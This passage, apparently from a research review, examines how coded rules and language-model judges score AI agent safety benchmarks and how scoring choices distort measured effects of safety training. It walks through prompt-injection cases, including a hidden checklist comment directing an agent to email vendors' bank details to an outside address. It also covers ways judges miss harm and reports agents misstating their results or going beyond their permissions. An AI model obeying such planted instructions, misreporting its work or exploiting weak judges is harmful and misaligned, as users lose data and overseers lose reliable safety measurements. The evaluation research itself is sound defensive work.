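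The same experiment also varied the kind of self-report the agent was asked for, which is closer to what training might change. With no claim of authorisation in either case, the judge caught the harm in 3 of 6 runs when the agent was asked for a one-line confirmation and in 4 of 6 when it was asked for a compliance statement. This does not support the worry that fuller self-reports hide harm from a judge, but six runs per wording are too few to rule it out. The agent's reports were also truthful. It refused when the researchers tried to make it confirm a deletion that had never happened, so the experiment did not test how the judge handles an outright lie.

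### Why a state reader is not a coded check

The state reader is a language model that selects what to inspect and when to stop, and interprets what it finds using a general definition of harm. A state check instead applies the same fixed test every time. The state reader can therefore detect harms for which nobody wrote a test, but it can also misclassify harmless changes as damage.

The state reader's verdicts also depend on which model it uses. On six OS-Harm runs with successful prompt injections, it caught five with a DeepSeek model and one with GPT-4.1. Setia and colleagues scored each run only once with each judge, so they could not measure how much a judge's verdicts vary when it scores the same run again.

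The benchmarks' own coded checks caught 8 of the 44 file-system harms and 15 of the 22 browser harms. The file-system figure is low largely because the researchers had deliberately changed the routes those checks were written for. On the eight file-system runs that kept the original route, the coded check caught seven harms, as many as the state reader.

Coded checks can still find harm that a trajectory does not show. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score 212 risky coding tasks without a judge. In one example, an agent installs a malicious package that silently sends out the user's credentials during installation. The trajectory may show only an install command and a success message, but the receiving server's log shows that the credentials arrived. Because the check reads a log as well as the final state of the files, it can also detect harm that leaves no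 lasting change on the user's machine.

In another of their runs, an agent took visible precautions but still caused harm. It had to rename some data files and found a suspicious program that was supposed to do the job. It tried the program on copies of the files in a folder it called a "sandbox", then rejected the program and renamed the files itself. The coded check found ten junk files in the user's real workspace. Working on copies had not restricted where the program could write. A transcript judge might well have credited the agent for its precautions. If safety training teaches agents to take such precautions, runs like this could become more common, and a judge that reads only the transcript would overstate the benefit of the training.

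Results from Ye and colleagues suggest that giving judges more evidence is not always enough to improve their grading. Their plain judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations, even though it had received every tool call and the source code of the coded grader. When the researchers added the complete logs from the services the agent had used, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The coded grader did better in this case because it mechanically applied its rules, which looked for forbidden values in the same tool calls the judge had received.

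That result complicates the comparison by Setia and colleagues. Their transcript judge answered in one response, while the state reader averaged 24 tool calls per OS-Harm run. Some of the state reader's advantage in the other environments may have come from investigating for longer, not only from seeing different evidence.

The combined judge had the state reader's tools and the trajectory, but it made only about 13 calls on the same OS-Harm runs. In every environment it caught fewer harms than the two separate judges together, though by only one or two runs in the file system and the browser. Giving a judge the agent's account apparently led it to investigate less, so researchers who want both kinds of evidence may do better to collect two separate verdicts.

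### Coded rules and a judge on the same agent runs

In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues report a "disagreement rate" of 5.7% to 15% between the coded rules and the transcript judge across the seven models, but it counts only the runs that the judge passed and the rules flagged. Runs that the judge flagged and the rules passed are often far more common. For o3-mini, the judge's unsafe rate was 40 percentage points higher than the rules' rate, so the two graders must have disagreed on at least 40% of the runs used to calculate those rates.

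A reversal like the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5 also appears in the Claude family. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4, the unsafe rate fell by 2 points under the judge and rose by 16 points under the rules.

These rates exclude runs in which, according to the judge, the agent never reached the dangerous part of the task, so the coded rate also depends on the judge. The last two columns below include those runs, counted as having no harm.

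| Model | Runs left out | Judge, runs kept | Rules, runs kept | Judge, all runs | Rules, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 51.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 65.8% | 32.6% | 36.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.3% | 34.0% |

Under the judge, GPT-5's unsafe rate is 13 points lower than GPT-4o's among runs that reached the danger, but only 2 points lower across all runs, because GPT-5 reached the danger more often. Under the rules, GPT-5 is much less safe than GPT-4o in both cases.

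Hu and colleagues also exclude runs in which the agent proved incapable, and the judge makes that decision too. On the remaining runs, DeepSeek-V3.2's harmful rate was 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Over all runs, the gap was about 15 points, because the newer model failed less often.

A training experiment could have the same problem. If safety training makes an agent give up early more often, dropping those runs removes some of the cases in which it avoided harm, but keeping them counts incompetence as safety. The judge may also misclassify these runs. It put 42% of the 100 expert-labelled GPT-4o runs in the "never reached the danger" category, while the experts put 21% there.

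Of the runs that the experts thought had reached the danger, the experts marked 90% unsafe and the judge marked 45%. The coded rules flagged only 33% of the GPT-4o runs that the judge had kept. The two sets of runs differ, but both automatic graders appear to have missed a large share of what experts considered unsafe.

The judge's error rate may differ between models. If the published percentages all refer to the same runs, the judge passed about 17% of the GPT-4o runs that the rules had flagged and about 26% of the GPT-5 runs. That would make GPT-5 look safer than it should compared with GPT-4o, although the rules may have flagged some harmless runs.

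### When both graders disagree with the experts

Most agent safety benchmarks have few expert labels, so the most extensive comparison of rules, judges and experts comes from tests of whether agents complete their tasks. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents based on four language models. Experts labelled each run for success, side effects and repetition. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed on success 89% of the time.

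The benchmarks' coded rules marked as successful only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. When the rules marked a run as successful, experts agreed 84% of the time. The best of the 12 judges caught 83% of the successful runs, but experts agreed with only 70% of its positive verdicts. On WebArena, for example, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent succeeded in 55% of runs according to the experts, 64% according to a GPT-4o judge and 31% according to the rules.

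The errors also varied between agents, enough to change which one scored higher. The table shows GPT-4o's success rate minus Qwen2.5-VL's, in percentage points, on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | +14.2 | +13.0 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | +9.0 | −2.6 | −3.9 |
| WorkArena++ | +4.6 | −3.4 | −6.9 |

On WebArena and WorkArena++, the judge and the rule-based grader both scored Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts rated GPT-4o higher. A researcher with only the two automatic graders would have taken their agreement as confirmation of the wrong result. The judge was GPT-4o, so bias toward its own runs cannot explain why it scored Qwen2.5-VL higher.

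On WebArena, the judge and the rules both wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The judge overstated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8, while the rules understated Qwen2.5-VL's by 4 points and GPT-4o's by 17. Lù and colleagues don't trace the reversal to any one cause, but they give examples of how each kind of error can arise. In one run, Qwen2.5-VL opened the wrong product page but wrote that it was the right one, and a judge accepted this. The rules could reject a correct answer because the agent wrote a full sentence when the check required only a name.

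The second example suggests how safety training could produce differential error in a coded check. An agent that learns to add warnings or qualifications to its answers may fail a check that expects an exact phrase. This would affect measurements of usefulness more than measurements of harm, and it could make safety training appear to reduce usefulness more than it does.

The side-effect labels are the most relevant to safety, since they record unnecessary actions that could have had unintended consequences. In its best configuration, a GPT-4o mini judge flagged 76% of the runs that experts had labelled as having side effects, but only 7% of its flags were correct. If a training method halved the real side effects, the number of runs flagged by such a judge would fall by less than 4%. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so current judges may do much better.

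## Re-scoring the same runs with a different coded rule

Two coded rules for the same attack can be different graders, even though each always returns the same verdict on the same log. The programmers who write them can disagree about how closely the agent's action must match the attacker's goal, or about what verdict a state check should give when the agent never acted.

The studies below compare defences, prompts and models, and none re-scores an agent before and after safety training. They are relevant here because they show how each scoring rule goes wrong. Several of the errors depend on how often the agent uses its tools, which safety training can change.

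### Counting the tool or checking how the agent used it

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, re-scored 258 stored runs in which an attacker had planted instructions in an email, file or database that the agent would read. The runs came from GPT-5.6-terra and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without defences. When any use of a tool on the attacker's list counted as a successful attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 21.7%. It fell to 1.2% under a stricter rule that also checked the arguments the agent passed to the tool, such as an email's recipient.

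Those percentages correspond to 56 runs and 3 runs, so the looser rule mislabelled 53. An example adapted from Shaw's shows how an agent that resists an attack can count as compromised:

1. The user asks the agent to open a checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor is in the company's database.
2. The checklist contains a hidden comment, which tells the agent to look up the vendors' bank accounts and email them to an outside address.
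3. The agent ignores the comment and searches the database for the vendors' names, as the user asked.
4. The theft would also have needed the database tool, so that tool is on the attacker's list. The log shows that the agent used it, and the looser rule records a successful attack.

The stricter rule searches the log for an email to the attacker's address, finds none and records a failed attack.

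The looser rule therefore partly measures how often the agent does its job. It wrongly flagged 53 of the 255 runs in which the attack failed by the stricter rule, a false-alarm rate of 21%. If that rate stayed the same through training, the measured effect would be only about a fifth smaller than the true one. But the rate would probably change, because the false alarms come from legitimate work. If training taught an agent to abandon any task that involved a suspicious document, the false alarms would disappear, and the measured ASR could fall by 20 points even if the training prevented no attacks. An agent that learned to ignore planted instructions and finish the task would not score any better under this rule.

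Shaw treats the stricter verdict as the truth, but that verdict also depends on a definition. In the published example, the rule checks only the address on the email. An agent that obeyed the comment by pulling up the bank accounts, but stopped before sending them, would pass.

Counting tool names works unless the user's task and the attack need the same tool. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a benchmark called DirectInject, where the user asks for a summary of a document and answers to questions about it. The agent needs no tools for that, so any call to the attacker's chosen tool is unauthorised.

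### How exactly the attack has to succeed

The same study scored a second benchmark, AgentDojo, under two rules. AgentDojo's agents handle simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and an attacker plants instructions in the tool outputs. The strict rule counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal, so a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failed attack. The relaxed rule also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete details as successful.

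Zhang and colleagues were testing a defence that turns all text from outside sources into an image before the model reads it, because models are less inclined to obey instructions that arrive in a picture. They ran seven attack templates on each of 130 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal, and counted a pairing as compromised if any template worked. Three of their ten models show the range of results:

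| Model | ASR without → with defence, strict rule | ASR without → with defence, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% → 41.5% | 86.2% → 47.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% → 7.7% | 32.3% → 12.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 32.3% → 23.8% | 32.3% → 26.2% |

The relaxed rule raised the ASR by at most 5.4 points without the defence and 6.2 points with it. Under both rules, the defence helped all nine models that had been vulnerable at all, so the choice of rule hardly matters for judging whether the defence works.

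However, the defence's effect was smaller under the relaxed rule for six models and larger for none. The drop was about 3 points at most, but for Grok 4.3 the effect fell by more than a quarter, from 8.5 points to 6.1.

One possible reason is that models misread long numbers in images. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to copy out the rendered pages, several got the number of zeros in an account number wrong. An agent that obeys the attacker but garbles the account number has still been hijacked, yet the strict rule counts this as a success for the defence. The researchers say this explanation fits their data but do not claim to have established it. If it is right, the defence changed the error rate of a coded check, so differential grader error can occur even when no language model does the grading.

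The strict rule is better for measuring how often the attacker would have been paid, but the relaxed rule is better for measuring whether training made the agent less obedient to strangers, because copying errors don't indicate better judgement.

### Scores that changed because the test changed

Shaw's most striking figure reflects a change in both the attacks and the scoring rule, so it does not come from re-scoring the same runs. The benchmark under audit had given Llama-3.1-8B an ASR of 62.8%, and Shaw's corrected version gave it 0%, or none of 43 attacks. The corrected version used the stricter rule and also delivered the attacks. The old software planted an attack only if a free-text field matched one of four hard-coded phrases. For 39 of the 43 attacks the field did not match, and the agent encountered whatever default content was in the shared environment instead.

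Nobody can now work out how much of the fall each change caused, because the old software saved only overall percentages, not trajectories. The 0% is also limited evidence that the model resists attacks. The model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 runs, so it had the chance to obey in those. But with only 43 attacks, a true rate of up to about 8% is still plausible, and Shaw's attacks were fixed texts that nobody had tuned against the model.

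A revision of Agent Security Bench (ASB) raises the same difficulty. ASB gives an agent a harmless task, tries to make it call an attacker's tool, and counts any such call as a successful attack. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, noticed that the benchmark inserted the attacker's tool into the agent's plan even when the agent had not selected it. When they let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%.

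This revision changed the test set-up and required new runs. A call now counts as a success only if the agent picked the tool itself. The 64-point drop shows how much the original figure depended on the benchmark's design, but it does not measure how much two graders disagree about the same behaviour.

Even in the revised version, a call to the attacker's tool counts as harm whatever the tool does. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a filter that removes suspicious instructions from tool results, and the ASR on ASB's original version was still 16%. They attribute the remaining successes to attacker tools that perform benign operations, which the filter is designed to let through.

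Their changes to AgentDojo also altered both set-up and scoring. Some planted instructions overwrote information that the user's task required, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could have completed the task. Some success checks were also too rigid. One task asks the agent to send a colleague a summary, and the check passes only if the colleague's inbox gains exactly one message. After the researchers fixed both problems, the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 61% to 72%. Like the exact-phrase checks described earlier, the inbox check could exaggerate how much safety training reduces task completion, for instance if the agent learned to send a short note about any suspicious text it found.

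### When the agent does nothing

An agent that makes no tool calls cannot call the attacker's tool, so ASB records every such run as a failed attack. Bounite and Iklassov measured how much of a defence's apparent success this can explain. The defence, instructional prevention, wraps the user's task in a warning about planted instructions. On Mistral-Nemo-12B it lowered the attack success rate by about 26 points, far more than the 6.2 points they allowed for irrelevant details such as the order of the tools. It stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it. In 76 of those runs (69%), the defended agent made no tool call and wrote out a plan in text instead.

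Because an attack on ASB can succeed only if the agent acts, the ASR is a product:

ASR = share of runs with a tool call × ASR among those runs

The table splits three of Bounite and Iklassov's results this way. The second defence, delimiters, puts markers around the user's task so the model can tell it apart from other text.

| Agent and defence | Runs with a tool call | ASR among those runs | Overall ASR |
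|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | 94.6% → 40.8% | 32.8% → 11.9% | 31.0% → 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% | 19.8% → 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% | 9.7% → 27.7% |

Mistral-Nemo-12B became both less active and less vulnerable to attacks. Qwen3.5-9B became less active, but when it did act, attacks worked about as often as before. The same delimiters made the Qwen3-8B agent more active and more vulnerable, and its ASR nearly tripled.

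Safety training could easily produce the Qwen3.5-9B pattern. Suppose that training left Mistral-Nemo-12B as susceptible to attack as before but reduced its activity as much as the warning did. Its ASR would fall from 31% to about 13%, an 18-point training effect due entirely to lower activity. A researcher who saw only the ASR could not distinguish this from real resistance to attack. This scenario is plausible because the small agent trained with AgentAlign did so badly on demanding tool-use benchmarks.

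A usefulness score on the same tasks will often expose the problem. Under instructional prevention, Llama-3.1-8B's task success fell from 50.5% to 17.0%, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 33.5% to 18.0%. But the score would not have exposed it for Mistral-Nemo-12B, which completed 2.3% of its tasks both with and without the defence, so only the count of tool calls shows what happened to that agent.

Researchers score inactive agents differently. Bounite and Iklassov count such runs as failed attacks because the agent had its chance and did not act, but they report the share of active runs and the ASR among them alongside the headline figure. Shaw calls the security of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B unmeasurable because the model could not produce a valid tool call on any of ten trivial tasks. These positions are compatible, since Bounite and Iklassov are scoring an agent that stopped acting, while Shaw is describing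 a model that was never able to act.

Leaving out the inactive runs has the same drawback as leaving out runs that never reach the danger. If training made an agent do nothing whenever it noticed an attack, the remaining runs would mostly contain attacks it had missed, and the ASR among them could rise even as fewer attacks succeeded overall. How inaction is scored should also depend on the task. In ASB the user wants something harmless, so an agent that does nothing has failed the user. Where the user's own request is harmful, as in AgentHarm, making no tool call may be what the training was meant to achieve.

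### Runs that broke

ASB has only two verdicts, so a test that crashes also counts as a failed attack. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs of the benchmark, the software that serves the model rejected all 400 requests because of how ASB formats its messages. ASB reported an ASR of 0% each time, although no model had received the attacks.

A partial failure is harder to notice. With the delimiter defence, between 64 and 71 of Mistral-Nemo-12B's 400 requests failed in this way, compared with 4 without it. These failures hid an increase in vulnerability. ASB's figures showed an ASR of 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it, but on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the ASR was 35.6% with the defence and 30.3% without it.

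Dropping broken runs assumes that they would have turned out like the rest. In one of the delimiters runs, 120 attacks succeeded and 71 requests never reached the model. Depending on how those 71 would have gone, the ASR over all 400 cases could be from 30.0% to 47.8%. Bounite and Iklassov recommend adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", and reporting how many runs received it.

Training can change how often a run breaks, even though it does not change how a server handles messages. A fine-tuned model may write malformed tool calls, or write such a long explanation that it reaches the output limit before taking any action. If the rule scores those runs as failed attacks, damage to the model looks like improved safety.

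### Runs with missing or conflicting evidence

When a grader can return a third verdict, researchers must decide how to count the runs that receive it. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 86 tasks governed by "skills", which are files of instructions for a particular kind of job. Coded rules search the agent's files and command history for evidence that it broke or met a requirement, such as a requirement to delete private notes after use. If there isn't enough evidence of either, the verdict is inconclusive.

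Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got these results with two of the models that can run it:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Inconclusive | Unsafe, among runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% | 49% |

Opus 4.7 is safer than Sonnet 4.6 when measured by the unsafe rate, which in effect treats inconclusive runs as harmless. The ranking reverses if the measure is the safe rate, or if inconclusive runs are left out. The grader's verdict on each run is the same in all three comparisons.

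Some runs contain evidence of both safe and unsafe behavior. In one, the agent wrote a changelog that matched the signs of compliance but also committed the change itself, although the skill required it to hand that step to another tool. SLBench's rule gives priority to unsafe evidence. To measure the effect of this rule, Chen and colleagues reran 16 tasks with Sonnet 4.6 and recorded both kinds of evidence in each run. Six runs had both. The unsafe rate was 37.5% when unsafe evidence took priority, 18.8% when safe evidence did, and zero when mixed runs counted as inconclusive.

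Giving safe evidence priority removed only three of the six unsafe verdicts, even though all six came from mixed runs. This is probably because the grader requires several separate signs of compliance to score a run as safe, and some of the runs had only one or two.

Chen and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that the unsafe signs were mostly actions, such as running a forbidden command, while the safe signs were mostly text, such as mentioning the right idea. The changelog run fits that description well, but another of their examples fits less well because the "unsafe" sign was a missing schedule number in a file the agent had written. Sixteen tasks and one model are too few to show how common mixed evidence is.

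The argument is stronger for training experiments than for comparisons of models. Suppose training only taught an agent to mention safety requirements more often. A coded rule that gives safe evidence priority could give the agent a higher safety score for the extra text, much as a transcript judge that accepts the agent's statements without checking them would, but a rule that gives unsafe evidence priority would not.

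The scoring rule also affects how large an improvement looks. Chen and colleagues rewrote the skills for 12 tasks to make the requirements easier to spot, then ran the same agent again. Unsafe runs fell from 11 to 5, but safe runs rose only from 0 to 2, because most of the runs that were no longer unsafe became inconclusive. In four of these that they reviewed by hand, the agent had avoided the original violation but had not left all the proof of compliance required for a safe score. In a separate test of a safety checklist, they counted such runs as safe and reported an increase from 0 to 7 safe runs out of 11. They had selected those 11 tasks because the agent had failed them, so a second run might have shown some improvement even without the checklist.

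### A benchmark where the rule made little difference

The largest re-scoring changed the results least. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether office agents act only when company records permit it, for example by refusing a payment above the requester's approval limit. Coded audits check what the agent did and disclosed. Zhao and Lin re-scored all 20,022 of their archived runs with improved audits, then tried an alternative treatment of 35 cases in which agents had disclosed support-ticket details. The pooled safety score of 12 models rose from 0.880 to 0.885, and the order of the models did not change.

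The bound on differences given earlier explains why. The pooled score covers about 6,700 runs in which the agent should have held back, so changing the verdict on 35 of them can move it by at most about half a percentage point. The models' scores were also far apart, ranging from 0.627 to 0.991. Many arguments about coded rules probably concern too few runs to change the result, and counting the disagreements in both arms is an easy way to check.

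Other choices in the same benchmark mattered more. Zhao and Lin tested three versions of their audits on 284 cases that language-model agents had written to expose scoring errors. The first version scored 178 correctly, the second 229 and the third 266. The first version did worst on cases in which an agent finished its legitimate task and then went beyond its permissions. It scored 4 of these 47 cases correctly, while the third version scored 41. Training that stopped an agent from doing this would have had almost no measured effect under the first version. The 284 cases were built to be difficult, so error rates on ordinary runs may be much lower.

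The treatment of unusable runs had a larger effect than the 35 disclosures. Zhao and Lin left out 174 runs in which the agent had asked for a verification that the test had no scripted reply to. Counting these runs as failures lowers the share of task pairs in which a model both refuses the forbidden request and completes the permitted one. The share falls by 0.2 to 7.7 points depending on the model, a spread wider than nearly all the gaps between neighbouring models on that measure. This scoring rule penalises models that stopped to check, a habit that safety training may well try to instil.

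## Re-scoring the same runs with a different judge model or prompt

Researchers can vary more in a language model judge than in a coded rule: the model, the wording of its instructions, the order in which it receives the evidence, and the cutoff that turns a score into a verdict. Few have tried this on stored agent runs, and most of those who have lack human labels to show which judge was right. Studies of chat models provide some of the missing evidence.

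### Three judges on the same agent runs

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 263 tasks. Each task came with a skill like those in *SLBench*, but taken from a public marketplace and carrying a hidden risk. In 124 tasks the risk depends on context, because the skill's procedure would be acceptable if the user had authorised it but goes beyond what the user asked for. The agents worked in a sandbox where stand-in programs recorded outside requests, such as deployments, without carrying them out.

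Three judges then scored four agents' runs on those 124 tasks. Each judge was an agent that could open the files and logs left by a run. They were instructed to count an attempt at a forbidden action as dangerous even if the action failed or reached only a stand-in. The table shows the share of runs that each judge marked dangerous.

| Agent's model | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (main judge) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
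|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 38.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 33.9% | 39.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 33.1% | 25.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 25.8% | 21.8% |

All three judges rated GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less safe than the other two models, but the Gemini judge reversed the order of those two. The gaps between models changed more than their order did. GLM 5.1 was 4 points safer than GPT-5.4 under the main judge and nearly 18 points safer under the Gemini judge.

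Agreement rates would not have predicted this. Averaged over the four agents, Haiku agreed with the main judge on 89.0% of runs and Gemini on 78.5%. Given how often Gemini and the main judge each label runs dangerous, they would agree on about 56% by chance. Gemini agreed with the main judge almost as often on GLM 5.1's runs (77.1%) as on GPT-5.4's (79.7%). But switching to Gemini added only 3 dangerous runs for GPT-5.4, because the disagreements mostly cancelled out, while it removed 14 for GLM 5.1.

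Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the two alternative judges often failed to follow their instructions. Haiku tended not to flag forbidden actions that had failed, reached a stand-in or looked read-only. A judge that does this would understate the benefit of training an agent not to attempt such actions, as would a state check that counts only completed harm.

The Gemini judge had a more basic fault. It opened no evidence files in 64.5% of its completed calls, so it often had only its instructions and a description of the task. A verdict based only on those cannot depend on what the agent did, so comparing such verdicts from before and after training would show no effect except by chance, however much the agent had improved. These verdicts can still agree fairly often with a careful judge's, probably because most agents fail some tasks and few fail others.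 Agreement rose substantially when the Gemini judge did open files, so anyone using a judge of this kind should check how often it opens them. Liu and colleagues don't report the 64.5% separately for each agent, so the wider gap between GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.1 remains unexplained.

The judges agreed less about warnings than about actions. Haiku matched the main judge on whether the agent had recognised the risk and told the user in 79.8% of runs, and Gemini did so in 66.8%. The effects of training that mainly teaches an agent to give warnings would therefore be harder to measure consistently than those of training that stops the dangerous action.

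### Judges that start from a reference answer

Changing the judge made almost no difference in *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,632 decisions for models that control robots. The model sees a user's request and one or more images of the scene. It picks a type of response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or calling for human help, then names the risk and proposes the next step, which no robot carries out.

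The researchers scored the full responses of five models with GPT-5, then again with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No model's score moved by more than 1.5 points. Claude ranked the models in the same order as GPT-5 on both the single-image and multi-image tasks. Gemini matched that order on the multi-image tasks, and on the single-image tasks it reordered only three models that had been within 1.9 points of one another. Two of the five models were versions of the same small model, before and after the researchers fine-tuned it for safety. Fine-tuning raised its score by between 12.6 and 14.9 points under every judge, on both sets of tasks.

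The scoring procedure limits how much a judge can change the result. Code first checks whether the model chose the correct type of response, and fails those that didn't without sending them to the judge. On the single-image tasks, this check failed 54.5% of the untrained model's responses and 21% of the trained model's. The judge scored the rest using a reference answer and a few narrow checks, such as whether the proposed step was valid. On 400 responses that two human experts had also scored, the three judges matched the experts' consensus 90% to 94% of the time.

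Liu and colleagues' judges also had a description of the expected safe behaviour, but they had to find the evidence in the files and logs of a long run, whereas Cui's judges received everything they needed in one short record. Most agent evaluations are more like Liu and colleagues', so the stability of *EmbodiSafety* is a poor guide to how much changing the judge would affect their results.

### The same evidence in a different order

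Bounite and Iklassov reordered the judge's input without changing its content, which is a smaller change than replacing the judge model. They took 98 tool calls that agents had proposed in an existing benchmark and gave each to seven judges in a packet containing the relevant policy, the conversation and the proposed call. The judge had to allow the call, block it or refer it to the user. Most judges saw each packet in a standard order and in ten random ones.

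Six of the seven judges changed their decision at least once on between 17% and 91% of the calls. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which saw only seven orders, did so on 7%. The least stable judges were three small open-weight models. When given identical packets, the six judges each changed their decision on at most 4 of 97 calls. Scoring every run twice without changing the packet, a natural reliability test, would therefore have made them all look dependable.

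The 91% figure counts a call if any of the eleven orders produced a different decision. Between two orders picked at random, each of the six judges changed its decision 7% to 47% of the time. For Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, 82% to 92% of the splits were only between allowing a call and referring it to the user, which is a smaller disagreement than between allowing and blocking it. Qwen3.5-9B, another of the least stable judges, both allowed and blocked the same call in 70 of its 87 splits. The three most stable judges split only between allowing and blocking.

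These judges decided whether an action should go ahead, but a judge that scores finished runs also receives its instructions, the task, the logs and the agent's report in some order. Using the same order before and after training makes the comparison repeatable, though the result may still depend on that order. It is worse if the evaluation software changes between the two rounds, for instance by moving the agent's final report above the tool log, because the measured training effect would then include any change in scores caused by the new order.

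Bounite and Iklassov reduced the problem by asking each judge about three orders and accepting a decision only if the answers agreed. Contradictory decisions about the same call fell from 3–47% to 0–2%, but the judges gave no decision on 5–65% of calls, depending on the model. A researcher measuring an unsafe rate could avoid these abstentions by averaging the verdicts over several orders.

### Two pipelines with one set of criteria

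*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a broader comparison in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak private information during ordinary office work. Each institute designed six tasks and ran all twelve in its own pipeline, with ten runs per task for each of three unnamed agents.

Both pipelines used the same judge model and the same yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained an API key, but they differed in their tools, user-simulation software, and runs. The results therefore show how well a finding holds up when the evaluation is rebuilt, but they cannot isolate the effect of the judge. The table gives the share of scored runs that met every applicable safety criterion.

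| Agent | Singapore's tasks, run in Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run in Korea | Korea's tasks, run in Singapore | Korea's tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51.7% | 56.7% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| B | 100% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| C | 55.0% | 47.5% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Agent B was the safest in all four columns. A and C were closer and swapped places on Singapore's tasks. The pipelines' results differed more on competence. On Korea's tasks, B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's pipeline, while A met the most in Korea's, by 90.2% to 84.5%.

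People checked the judge on a tenth of the runs and agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. The judge is less reliable for scoring whole runs, because one wrong criterion can change whether a run counts as fully safe. In Singapore's sample, people agreed with it on every criterion in only 91.7% of runs. The judge's accuracy may also have varied by agent. In Korea's sample, it matched the human reviewer on all 64 safety criteria for agent A but on 59 of 64 for agent B, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

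Most disagreements were about how to apply a criterion rather than what the agent had done. In one run, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The judge called this safe and described not opening the issues as a protective measure. The human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had never handled the secrets. If training made an agent read less of its input, the judge would record an improvement in safety, while the reviewer would treat the criterion as untested.

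The share of safety criteria that were "not applicable" varied between the pipelines. For agent C on Korea's tasks, it was 19.1% in Korea's pipeline and 2.5% in Singapore's. Baek and colleagues exclude these criteria from the safety score, so they report the share of excluded criteria next to the score.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varies the judge's instructions more thoroughly than any agent study does, though it uses chat models. Six models answered the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under 12 different prompts. Every prompt defined a harmful answer as one with specific, actionable information for doing what the request described. The prompts differed in whether they told the judge to assess the answer claim by claim or as a whole,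 and in whether they gave the judge the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of the four combinations.

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Most of the variation came from rewordings that were meant to be equivalent. A claim-by-claim prompt that addressed the judge as "a senior AI safety evaluator" gave DeepSeek V3 a rate of 15.3%, while another version that used "a seasoned content safety specialist" gave 33.3%.

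Much of the overall swing came from requests for copyrighted text. Their measured harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with 5.4 points or less for every other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could move the pooled rate by about 10 points, while all the other categories together could move it by less than 3. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether these answers are harmful, for example when an answer paraphrases a protected text. An agent benchmark may have similar categories, such as actions whose authorisation is unclear. If training mostly changes behaviour in those categories, the wording of the judge's prompt could largely determine the measured effect.

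The order of the six models was more stable than their rates. The average rank correlation between two prompts (Kendall's tau, for which 1 means identical orders) was 0.89, which corresponds to a reversal of roughly one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 was always the safest or tied for safest. The reversals occurred among the other four models. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two prompts in 84% of the resamples.

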